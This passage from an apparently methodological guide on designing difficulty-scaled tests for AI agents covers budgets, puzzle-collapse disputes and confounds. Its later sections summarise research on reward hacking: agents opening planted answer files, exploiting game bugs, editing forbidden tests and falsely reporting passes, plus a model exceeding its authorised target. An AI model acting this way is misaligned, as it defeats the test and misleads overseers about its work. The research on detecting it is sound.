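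Changing the harness can also change the effect of other settings, such as reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 45 points between low and maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, its score was nearly the same at every effort level, and it scored higher with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The Standard score also fell from 35.2% with no effort to 17.5% at low effort, so a tester can't assume that more reasoning always helps.

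### Varying the budgets

A tester can find out whether a budget is limiting a system by running the same instances with several budgets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this for reasoning effort by plotting each model's results at different levels as a connected line, which typically flattens as thinking time increases. JafariRaviz and colleagues varied the number of queries instead. These are the shares of the maximum reward found on one instance of TreeSearch:

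| System | 36 queries | 48 queries | 60 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning mode | 58% | 63% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 91% | 95% |
| Simple program | 94% | 96% | 97% |

Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing from extra queries, which fits its tendency to commit to one branch. GPT-5 was still improving at 60 queries, so its result at that budget isn't an upper limit. A tester who used only the first two budgets might have concluded that GPT-5 had nearly levelled off. The simple program's scores show that 36 queries were enough to do well.

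For the delivery test, the tester could raise the step limit from 30 to 60, 120 and 240 while keeping the token and time limits generous, then vary the token limit with a generous step limit. If all the limits rose together, the tester could not tell which one had mattered. The tester should also record how many attempts hit each limit, since an agent that ran out of tokens may have been able to finish with more. Time limits need care because a slow server can use up the time even when the agent has not changed. Token and step limits are easier to reproduce, but a time limit is still appropriate when the real task has a deadline.

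A tester can also use a fixed total budget of steps for one long attempt or several short ones, such as one delivery attempt of 1,200 steps or twenty of 60. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting the budget can't improve on the best single-attempt strategy in their tasks, yet splitting consistently helped the language models they tested. A fresh start gives another chance to a model that commits too early. A tester looking for an upper limit should try both and report the total budget as well as the limit per attempt.

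### When to stop

The tester should write the stopping rule before the first run. One reasonable rule is to add a harder level whenever a system passes more than half of 100 new instances at the current top level. The tester can use the fitted difficulty equation to choose a setting with a predicted success rate of 10–25%, then repeat the process. Testing for an upper limit can stop when the highest success rate still plausible given the results is too low to matter. For example, if users will make 20 tries and a chance below 20% of at least one success is acceptable, 300 failures on different instances are enough.

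Before counting those failures, the tester has to show that the tasks are possible. Keren and colleagues first run each task's stored sequence of correct tool calls and reject the task if the sequence fails. They give their checking agent hints because a competent agent may fail a valid task that is difficult. If every available agent fails a task, that is therefore a reason to inspect it but not to call it broken. A task is broken if the correct solution fails with the agent's own tools and limits, if the instructions leave out something necessary, or if the verifier gives the wrong verdict.

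Unexpected passes also need inspection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

A score of zero on valid tasks puts an upper limit on the success rate of one model with one harness, at the tested settings and budgets. It doesn't show that the model would fail with better memory, more steps or more tries. The fitted curve can help show whether a zero is surprising. At 40 deliveries, where the illustrative curve predicts 2.7% success, an agent would fail 30 times in a row about 45% of the time, so that result fits the gradual decline seen at smaller sizes. At 34 deliveries, the curve predicts 6.3%, and 100 failures in a row would happen less than once in 600 such tests. That result might mean that the agent ran into a step limit,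 or that the task gets harder more quickly than the curve predicts. Running the same 34-delivery instances with twice as many steps would help separate these explanations.

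## Checking that the scale measures difficulty and not something else

When success falls as a parameter rises, the tasks may have become harder to solve, or something else may have changed too. For example, the answers may have become longer, or some tasks may no longer have a solution. Both of these problems came up in a 2025 dispute over whether results on a set of puzzles showed a limit to AI reasoning.

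### The puzzles and the collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles with adjustable sizes. They mainly wanted to compare reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with standard models, which don't.

| Puzzle | Task at size n | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
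| Checker Jumping | Swap n red checkers with n blue ones along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs, then roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | roughly in line with n |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and the standard DeepSeek-V3. Each made 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

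The standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

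### Lawsen's objections

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the test. One objection was that the output limit of 64,000 tokens was too low for any model to write out the solution for 13 disks. At about 10 tokens per move, that solution takes about 82,000 tokens, while the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes above 12 disks.

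But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse itself. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before 9 disks, and the 255 moves for 8 disks take about 2,550 tokens, 4% of the budget.

Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes an answer that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". A tester can check this from the list of moves, which will be legal but unfinished if the model stopped early and will contain an illegal move if it lost track of the disks. Shojaee and colleagues report in their revised paper that the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came around move 40 or 50, so early stopping is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

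Some answers contain an illegal move and also stop early. *BeyondBench* (2025), a generated reasoning test, includes an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct and the 23rd was illegal. The model continued, then wrote at move 63 that it had finished.

Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves directly. The models did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens each, but Lawsen notes that there were too few runs for a reliable success rate. This format also changes what the test measures. The program is the same for 15 disks as for 3 and appears in many textbooks, so writing it shows that a model knows the method but not that it can carry it out.

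Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the method in the prompt didn't help them with the Tower of Hanoi. Together, the two results suggest that the models already had a correct method for the puzzle but failed to apply it accurately for long enough. Providing a method didn't help with Checker Jumping either, but that is weaker evidence because the method was a general trial-and-error search that doesn't specify which move to make.

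Lawsen's strongest objection is that the original River Crossing test included puzzles with no solution and counted every answer to them as a failure. With a boat for three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The revised paper leaves these puzzles out and notes that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. The impossible puzzles therefore explain the zeros at the top of the scale but not the failures at the bottom. Another fault in the scale is that the boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger puzzles, so going from three pairs to four changes both the number of pairs and the boat's capacity.

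Lawsen also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, while Blocks World offers many choices at every step. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree and compare sizes only within each puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing.

### Replications with solvable puzzles

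In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles using Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each setting. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across the river, a boat for three can get at most five, and a boat for four can get any number.

As with the SAT puzzles described earlier, a larger puzzle can be easier than a smaller one. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because the bigger boat allows a simple plan, in which one pair ferries the others across one pair at a time. This plan takes 197 crossings, but it never separates an actor from their own agent. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so the solver needs a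 more complicated plan.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the five-pair puzzle has very few valid routes. They also say that larger puzzles with the same boat have more valid routes, but by their own rule those puzzles have no solution.

The Tower of Hanoi results were closer to the original ones. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 disks, so the limit on output was not the cause. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at only 4 disks, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. But splitting the answer into short requests doesn't remove the effect of length, because the model still has to make 255 correct moves in a row to solve the puzzle with 8 disks.

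### Reliability per move

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, whatever the size of the puzzle, and one wrong move ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer with L moves is then:

P(success) = p^L

With 99.9% reliability per move, a model solves 7 disks 88% of the time and 10 disks 36% of the time, though no single move has become harder:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
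|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its success rate falls from 73% with 5 disks to under 1% with 9. This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The doubling also makes progress look slow, since making a model's errors ten times rarer adds only about 3.3 disks to the size of puzzle it can solve half the time.

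A tester can estimate how much of a fall in success is due to longer solutions by comparing the error rate per move at each size. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 25 attempts at 8 disks, which takes 255 moves. Five attempts are perfect, and the other 20 have their first error at move 80 on average. The model made 20 errors in 5 × 255 + 20 × 80 = 2,875 moves, or about 0.7% per move. If the rate is also 0.7% at 6, 7 and 9 disks, the longer solutions explain the fall in success. If it rises from 0.1% at 6 disks to 2% at 9, the individual moves are getting harder too, perhaps because the model has more disks to keep track of.

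The published results suggest that length is only part of the explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. If every move were equally reliable, the first error should come at about the same point for both sizes. With 25 attempts at each size, an average of 100 would have a 95% range of roughly 60 to 140, so the difference could be due to chance, but that is unlikely. Claude's near-perfect record at 5 disks is also better than the 73% expected if each move were 99% reliable.

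Some critics blamed the collapse on models' random choice of each token. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It then collapsed at 8 disks, whereas with the usual random choice it had solved 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks and collapsed at 9. Randomness was therefore not the main cause. Answer length could still contribute, because a model can make mistakes even when it always chooses the most probable token, and a longer answer gives it more opportunities to do so.

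The formula also assumes that an error is fatal, which is true for a list of moves but often false for an agent. A delivery agent that books the wrong van can cancel the booking. If it makes an error on 1% of steps and never corrects any, it completes 100 steps without a lasting error 37% of the time. If it corrects nine errors out of ten, that figure rises to 90%.

### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, SAT and Sudoku. The models did well at small sizes, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain point, often by more than 50%.

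The researchers argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually, so an abrupt fall is a sign of shallow pattern matching. But the formula p^L in their paper predicts an abrupt fall in the Tower of Hanoi even for a solver that follows the right algorithm with 99% reliability. They define the point of collapse as the size at which success falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point, even if the fall is gradual. Their results therefore show that these models also failed on larger puzzles, but don't explain why they failed. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have since appeared, so the sizes at which these six failed are a poor guide to current systems.

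### Other things that change with difficulty

Input length often grows with difficulty. Each new constraint in the delivery test adds a sentence to the instructions, so an agent may fail because it overlooks something in a longer text rather than because the schedule is harder to find. To check, the tester can instead add notes of the same length that impose no constraints, such as notes about van maintenance. If the notes lower success as much as the constraints do, the extra reading is the likely cause.

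Familiarity makes small puzzles look easier than they are. Many textbooks give the Tower of Hanoi solutions for 3 or 4 disks, so a model may recall them, whereas it has to work out the solution for 9. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did badly on River Crossing because the web has few examples of its larger versions. However, models also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which is the classic version, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. They may not have recognized it because the puzzle they were given used actors and agents instead.

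Disguising a puzzle can test whether a model is already familiar with it. The tester could write the same River Crossing puzzle about husbands and wives, about actors and agents, and about chemicals that each have a neutraliser and are safe near another chemical's neutraliser only when their own is present. If a model does better with the famous wording at small sizes but not at larger ones, it probably remembers the small solutions. If the new wording lowers success by a similar amount at every size, the wording may just be harder to understand. The tester can also disguise the Tower of Hanoi by starting from a random legal position, which keeps the rules but makes the textbook list of moves useless.

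A change in the mix of tasks between levels can also look like a change in difficulty. The mix changes in both the Time and Saju puzzles in NOLLI. A tester can detect this effect when the success rate stays the same within each task type but the overall rate falls. The tester can correct for it by recalculating each level's score as if the level had equal numbers of each type. The hypothetical model from earlier, which solves every ordinary Time instance and a tenth of the calendar ones, would then get 55% at both levels.

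A fixed limit on steps or tokens restricts an agent more as tasks get longer. When this affects results, more attempts hit the limit at harder levels, and the success rate recovers when the tester raises it. The tester should use the same harness at every level, since the harness also affects how quickly an agent uses its steps.

Scoring can also change between levels, as when a designer requires an efficient schedule only at Hard. The designer can correct for this by saving all the answers and rescoring them with one rule. If the gap in scores between levels shrinks, stricter scoring caused part of the original gap.

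The verifier should also match the instructions. Lawsen points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, but the verifier accepted any valid solution. Models may therefore have worked on a harder problem than they needed to. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution. A verifier can also be too lenient. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the other colour, but the verifier that Utsho and colleagues describe checks only that the square in between is occupied, so it would let a red checker jump over another red one.

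Discarding answers can also distort the scale. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the required format. They report 25 attempts per level, but DeepSeek-R1's score of 18.2% is impossible with 25 attempts. The format filter may have removed some, since 4 out of 22 would give that score. If models break the format more often in long answers, discarding those answers makes large puzzles look easier than they are. A report should therefore give the number of discarded answers at each level.

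### Keeping the answer the same length

A generator can often make a task harder without making the answer longer. For the Tower of Hanoi, it could ask for 31 moves starting partway through the 10-disk solution. The results can then be compared with those for the complete 5-disk puzzle, which also takes 31 moves. If a model does equally well on both, the number of disks doesn't explain why the larger puzzle is hard. If it does worse with 10 disks, length can't be the reason, though starting in the middle may cause some of the difficulty. Testing a section from the middle of a longer 5-disk solution would help to check that.

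Dellibarda Varela and colleagues similarly asked for a fixed number of moves in each request. But they scored the whole puzzle, so a model had to get more requests right when the puzzle had more disks. Comparing the success rate per request would have been fairer.

Another check is to change the format of the answer, as long as the tester knows what each format does not test. A full list of moves requires the model to use the right method and apply it without a mistake, while a program requires only the right method. A third option is to ask for the position of every disk after move 500. That answer is short, but a model could calculate it from the pattern without following the moves. If a model fails in all three formats, the length of the answer is an unlikely cause.

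### CogniLoad

The remaining remedy is to vary the parameters separately. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a generator of logic puzzles. Each puzzle begins with a list of people and their attributes, such as the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. Statements then change these attributes, for example by having everyone in green socks listen to electronic music. The model has to apply the statements in order and report one attribute of one person. The answer is a single sentence, however long the puzzle is.

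The generator has three parameters:

- Length is the number of statements: 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- Intrinsic difficulty, d, is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10. It sets the number of people and attributes, the number of values for each attribute, and the most conditions and changes that a statement can contain.
- The share of relevant statements, which change the person in the question, takes seven values from 5% to 95%. The other statements are distractors.

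This is a crossed design, a full grid like the one described earlier for the delivery test, with 4 × 5 × 7 = 140 settings. Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models, giving most of the open ones 100 puzzles per setting and the others 10. These are four models' success rates at the lowest and highest values of the first two parameters, averaged over everything else:

| Model | 20 statements | 250 statements | d = 1 | d = 10 |
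|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| o3 | 99% | 68% | 96% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97% | 27% | 88% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% | 27% | 82% | 36% |

Length had the largest effect. At 250 statements, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded more than half the time. Unexpectedly, most models did worse when 25–50% of the statements were relevant than when the share was lower or higher.

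To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's results:

log-odds = constant + a × d + b × log₁₀(length) + c × share + e × share²

The squared term allows success to fall and then rise again. For GPT-5, a is −0.39 and b is −5.11, so doubling the number of statements lowers the log-odds by 5.11 × 0.30, or about 1.5, the same as adding 4 to d. GPT-5's estimated success rate falls to 50% at 383 statements, but the longest puzzles had only 250, so this estimate assumes the curve keeps its shape beyond that length.

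### What the crossed design leaves mixed

Longer puzzles caused different types of error in different models. The test allowed about 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and the response together. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 349 of its 1,400 attempts, 317 of them because it exceeded this limit. At 250 statements, it exceeded the limit in 268 of 350 attempts. Its unusually steep decline with length was therefore mostly due to the number of tokens it used. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, only 80 of the 2,566 failures at 250 statements came from the limit, and nearly all the others were wrong answers, because length made the model lose track of the attributes.

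Some parameters also change more than their names suggest. Raising d makes statements longer. The average statement has 2 conditions and changes combined when d is 1, and 11 when d is 10. Two puzzles with the same number of statements can therefore differ greatly in length, and part of the effect of d may come from the extra reading.

The share of relevant statements has a similar problem. In a puzzle of 100 statements, raising the share from 5% to 95% removes 90 distractors but also adds 90 changes that the model has to follow. These effects work against each other, which might explain why success is lowest at intermediate shares. To measure the effect of distractors alone, a designer would need to add them while keeping the number of relevant statements fixed. This also makes the puzzle longer, so a third version, with the same amount of neutral text in place of the added distractors, is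 needed to separate distraction from length.

The chance of a lucky guess also falls as d rises, because there are more values to choose from. The smallest Qwen model in the test stayed close to this chance at every level:

| d | Possible values | Chance of a correct guess | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 28% |
| 5 | 6 | 17% | 19% |
| 7 | 8 | 13% | 14% |
| 10 | 10 or 11 | 9–10% | 11% |

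The model's success rate fell by two-thirds, but a program guessing at random would have shown most of the same drop. The same decline in a strong model would mean something different, since strong models rarely need to guess.

The regression, like the equation for the delivery test, assumes that the parameters don't interact. The data don't fully support this assumption, because Kaiser and colleagues found that the dip at intermediate shares became deeper as d rose and almost disappeared in the longest puzzles. Their design includes the settings needed to measure such interactions, but they leave that for later work.

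### A two-by-two design for the delivery test

A crossed design can be much smaller. Suppose the designer wants to know whether 24 deliveries are harder to schedule than 8, or just give the agent more opportunities to make a mistake. The test needs two sizes and the two arrangements of constraints mentioned earlier: separate districts, here of four orders each, and districts linked by constraints such as a shared van. At each size, both versions have the same number of orders, constraints and words, and the step limit leaves the same proportion of steps to spare. Running 100 new instances of each gives these success rates (all values illustrative):

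| | 8 deliveries | 24 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate districts | 90% | 73% |
| Linked districts | 80% | 30% |

The larger task is three times as long, so if only length mattered, completing it would be like completing three small tasks in a row. For separate districts, the expected success rate would then be 0.9³, or 73%, which matches the result. For linked districts, it would be 0.8³, or 51%, but the agent succeeded only 30% of the time. Length therefore explains the decline for separate districts but only part of the decline for linked ones. The links between districts probably make each decision harder as the schedule grows.

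The designer should check that this difference isn't due to chance. With 100 instances per setting, the true rate behind the measured 80% could be from 72% to 88%, which puts the prediction at 37–68%. The measured 30% has a range of 21–39%, which overlaps slightly with the prediction's. With 400 instances per setting, the ranges for the prediction and the measured rate would be about 44–59% and 26–34%, which don't overlap.

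### Tasks that are harder for one group of systems

Some confounds affect only certain systems. For example, a puzzle that appeared in one developer's training data would be easier for that developer's models than for others. Educational testers check for such problems, which they call differential item functioning, by looking for questions that are harder for people in one group than for equally able people in another.

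To apply this to the delivery test, the tester first estimates each system's ability from other settings, leaving out the one under suspicion. The tester then compares systems of similar ability from the two groups. Suppose the models in group A may have seen similar schedules in training, and those in group B have not (all values illustrative):

| Ability on the other settings | Group A | Group B | Ratio of the odds |
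|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50% | 25% | 3 |
| Higher | 75% | 50% | 3 |

The odds of success are three times as high for group A in both rows, so the setting is 1.1 units harder for group B on the Rasch scale. Comparing the groups' overall averages could be misleading, because one group may simply contain more strong models. A logistic regression can make the same comparison without sorting systems into rows:

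log-odds = constant + a × ability + b × group

The value of b shows how much difficulty differs between the groups. Adding an ability × group term shows whether that difference grows or shrinks among stronger systems.

This check needs many distinct systems in each group. It also can't detect a problem that affects every system equally, such as all the models having seen the puzzles in training. A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the setting is faulty, either. Models trained on more Korean text may do better on a Korean puzzle because they know the language better, and the designer has to decide whether the test is meant to measure knowledge of Korean.

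## Separating difficulty from changes in behaviour

Making a task harder can lower a system's success rate by causing more mistakes, but it can also lead the system to do something other than the task. An agent asked to schedule 8 deliveries may build the schedule as asked. With 40 deliveries, it may cancel the awkward orders, delete a constraint from the database, or copy a finished schedule that someone left in a file. If the verifier misses this, the success rate goes up although the agent is no better at scheduling. Researchers use the term reward hacking, or cheating, for earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

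Difficulty could encourage cheating because it makes honest work less likely to succeed and a shortcut more useful. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) reports that models working on hard software tasks typically begin with an honest attempt and start looking for the existing fix once that attempt stalls. These searches were concentrated on hard problems and rare on easy ones. Gui picked tasks whose scores varied between repeated attempts, so "hard" here mostly means near the limit of what the models can do.

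A vague request can also change what a system does, without any cheating. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested 14 models that could question a simulated user before starting work. With full instructions, the models scored 81–88% on shopping tasks. When the user began with a vague request, the models identified the intended product from 15 candidates only 22% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 usually committed to a task within about two turns. The verifier fails an agent that competently buys the wrong product, just as it fails one that can't shop. To distinguish these two failures, Dai and colleagues asked each model after every turn to rank the tasks the user might have in mind.

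### Cheating in games of adjustable difficulty

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures how cheating changes with difficulty. In its test set, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, agents play a text game with access to a simulated file system that contains planted shortcuts. One shortcut is a file containing the answer, and another is a bug in the game's code, which the agent can read. A program records whenever the agent opens the answer file or exploits the bug, so nobody has to judge the transcripts.

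The difficulty experiment used three games with five levels each:

| Game | What changes | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the tiles | 5 | 50 |

Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each difficulty level. For most models and games, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

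Ten runs per level are too few to compare two levels. If a model cheats in 3 of 10 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Two levels with the same true rate of 35% would differ by three or more cheating runs about a quarter of the time. The steady rise across the five levels is better evidence, because if difficulty had no effect and a model's five measured rates all differed, they would be in increasing order only once in 120 times.

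The harder levels also change more than difficulty. In Wordle, the player has to find a five-letter word from coloured feedback on each guess. Roth and colleagues made the game harder by allowing fewer guesses, which leaves the puzzle itself unchanged. With two guesses, winning is largely luck. The first guess can produce at most 243 patterns of feedback (3^5), and the second can be right for only one word per pattern. If the game chose from 1,000 words, for example, no honest strategy could win more than about 24% of the time. Opening files to look for the answer doesn't use up a guess. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it was searching for leaks because deduction seemed unlikely to work with one guess left.

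In the Tower of Hanoi, a planted bug lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one, and this shortcut saves more moves as the puzzle grows. It cuts the solution from 7 moves to 5 with 3 disks, and from 127 to 13 with 7 disks. Longer games also give the agent more chances to find a shortcut, just as they give it more chances to make a mistake. Longer games can't explain a rise in shortcut use in Wordle, because its harder levels have fewer turns.

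How often an agent cheats also depends on how easily it can find the shortcut. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the answer file was to find across six levels, from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it and placing it deep in the file system. Cheating fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. A designer who wants to isolate the effect of the honest task's difficulty should therefore keep the shortcut equally easy to find at every level.

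Some planted shortcuts don't clearly test honesty. The Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open one out of curiosity. But they argue that cheating is usually deliberate, since models often describe the shortcut in their reasoning and a model that cheated once in a series of games nearly always cheated again. Telling models not to exploit anything reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

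### Internal signs that a task is going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between difficulty and cheating in models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had three open models write short stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for stories where the task was going well from the average for stories where it was going badly. The difference is a direction, and the position of a model's activations along it gives a "task badness" score.

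To check the score, they told each model that its fix had failed the tests N times and that the last test run had taken M seconds. The score rose with N, levelling off at around 10 failures, but did not rise comparably with M. It therefore responded to failure rather than to large numbers in general.

They then ran the models on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. In the ten turns before Qwen3.6-27B first edited a forbidden test file, the score rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 points. When a cheating run was paired with a non-cheating one, the cheating run had the larger rise about three-quarters of the time (AUC 0.77, with 48 runs of each kind). No single score marked the point at which the model would cheat, because in 73% of the honest runs the score at some time reached the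 level at which other runs turned to cheating.

On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction from its activations lowered this to 39%, and subtracting twice as much lowered it to zero. But in 13 of 20 runs at the larger amount, the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. A tester who looked only at the cheating rate would have seen only an improvement. Even the moderate change was about ten times the natural rise before cheating, so ordinary variation in task badness probably explains only part of the behaviour.

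Results were less consistent in the other models. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise before cheating on the contradictory tests. On a business task with unclear instructions about whether copying a competitor's work was allowed, changing the activations had no effect on its cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the score was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. The experiments also cover only one or two tasks per model.

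If failures within a run encourage cheating, a delivery agent should cheat more when the harness reports each rejected schedule than when it gives a single verdict at the end. A tester could measure this effect by giving the agent the same instance with either no rejected schedules or ten in its history. The instance would be equally hard in both cases, so any difference in cheating would come from the history.

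### Size and structure can point the other way

Larger tasks don't always bring more cheating. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents three machine-learning tasks in which a planted shortcut raises the public score but fails on hidden data. In two of the tasks, honest modelling could make useful predictions, but copying values from matching training rows scored higher. The third had no pattern to learn, because the labels were coin flips. Averaged over the tasks, cheating fell as the dataset grew:

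| Rows in the dataset | Runs with cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.7% | 66.3–75.1% |
| 10,000 | 52.7% | 50.6–54.9% |
| 100,000 | 47.9% | 45.1–50.5% |

Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to learn. Each row has 50 features, and 80% of rows are used for training. With 100 rows, an agent has to estimate up to 50 weights from 80 examples, while with 10,000 rows it has 8,000 examples. If difficulty encourages cheating, agents should therefore cheat less on larger datasets. But cheating didn't fall with size on the task where rows from the same user or device appeared in both the training and public data. Prasad and colleagues think that agents keep using a shortcut when it remains the easiest way to get a high score.

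The coin-flip task is harder to reconcile with that idea. No honest method can beat 50% on it, yet it had the lowest cheating rate, 16.3%, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% on the other two. The scoring rule partly explains the low rate. Agents often read the test labels and used them to compare models, but the judges were told not to count this as cheating unless the final solution relied on the leak. The two judges also disagreed most on this task, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. Even so, the result suggests that impossible tasks don't always produce high rates of cheating, perhaps because an agent can report that it found no pattern.

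Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, studied failures other than cheating in teams of agents. Their 900 tasks have three levels of structural complexity, based on the number of agents, the number of turns and the complexity of the constraints. The effect of complexity depended on the type of failure:

| Failure | Trend as complexity rises |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks a rule under pressure from the others | No consistent trend in any model |
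| A false claim spreads through the team | Weak increase |
| Important information gets lost between agents | Weak increase |
| Private information leaks into a later task | Significant decrease for GPT-4.1 mini, but not for Qwen3.5-35B |

The levels may have missed what causes these failures. The more plausible Mazumder and colleagues made a false claim, the further it spread (a correlation of 0.41). How the agents were connected also mattered. With GPT-4.1 mini, a marked piece of information travelled only half the possible distance on average when several branches merged into one agent, but nearly the whole distance when agents could contact one another directly. The study doesn't compare these failures with task success, so it isn't clear that the more complex tasks were harder to complete. It also covers only four small or older models.

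### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A system that fails hard tasks could be making random mistakes or consistently doing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model at least 30 times on most questions and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two delivery agents each attempt the same ten instances many times and pass half their attempts. Agent A always solves five instances and never solves the other five, so its variance and incoherence are both 0. Agent B solves every instance half the time. Its average squared error is 0.5 per instance and its variance is 0.25, so its incoherence is 50%.

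Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. They grouped the questions by how long the models reasoned and found more incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. They use reasoning length as a stand-in for complexity, and accuracy was indeed lower in those groups. They conclude that advanced systems on complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal.

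However, reasoning length is a result of the attempt rather than a property of the task. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was much more incoherent, though accuracy was similar. Both halves answered the same question, so complexity can't explain the difference. The model may have been unsure in some attempts, which could produce both longer reasoning and less consistent answers. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The study is therefore stronger evidence that long attempts tend to be inconsistent than that complexity causes the inconsistency.

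A tester can study the effect of complexity directly by using a generator to set the number of deliveries in advance and measuring incoherence at each size. Pass-or-fail results would not be enough. If an agent passes an instance with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence, which is variance divided by error, equals p and would fall automatically as tasks got harder. Recording which constraints each schedule breaks would show whether the agent keeps making the same mistake.

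These results are compatible with the evidence on cheating. Hägele and colleagues believe that scoring well on their tasks generally meant doing what the designers intended, so models had little reason to pursue a different goal. A planted shortcut gives models a reason to do so.

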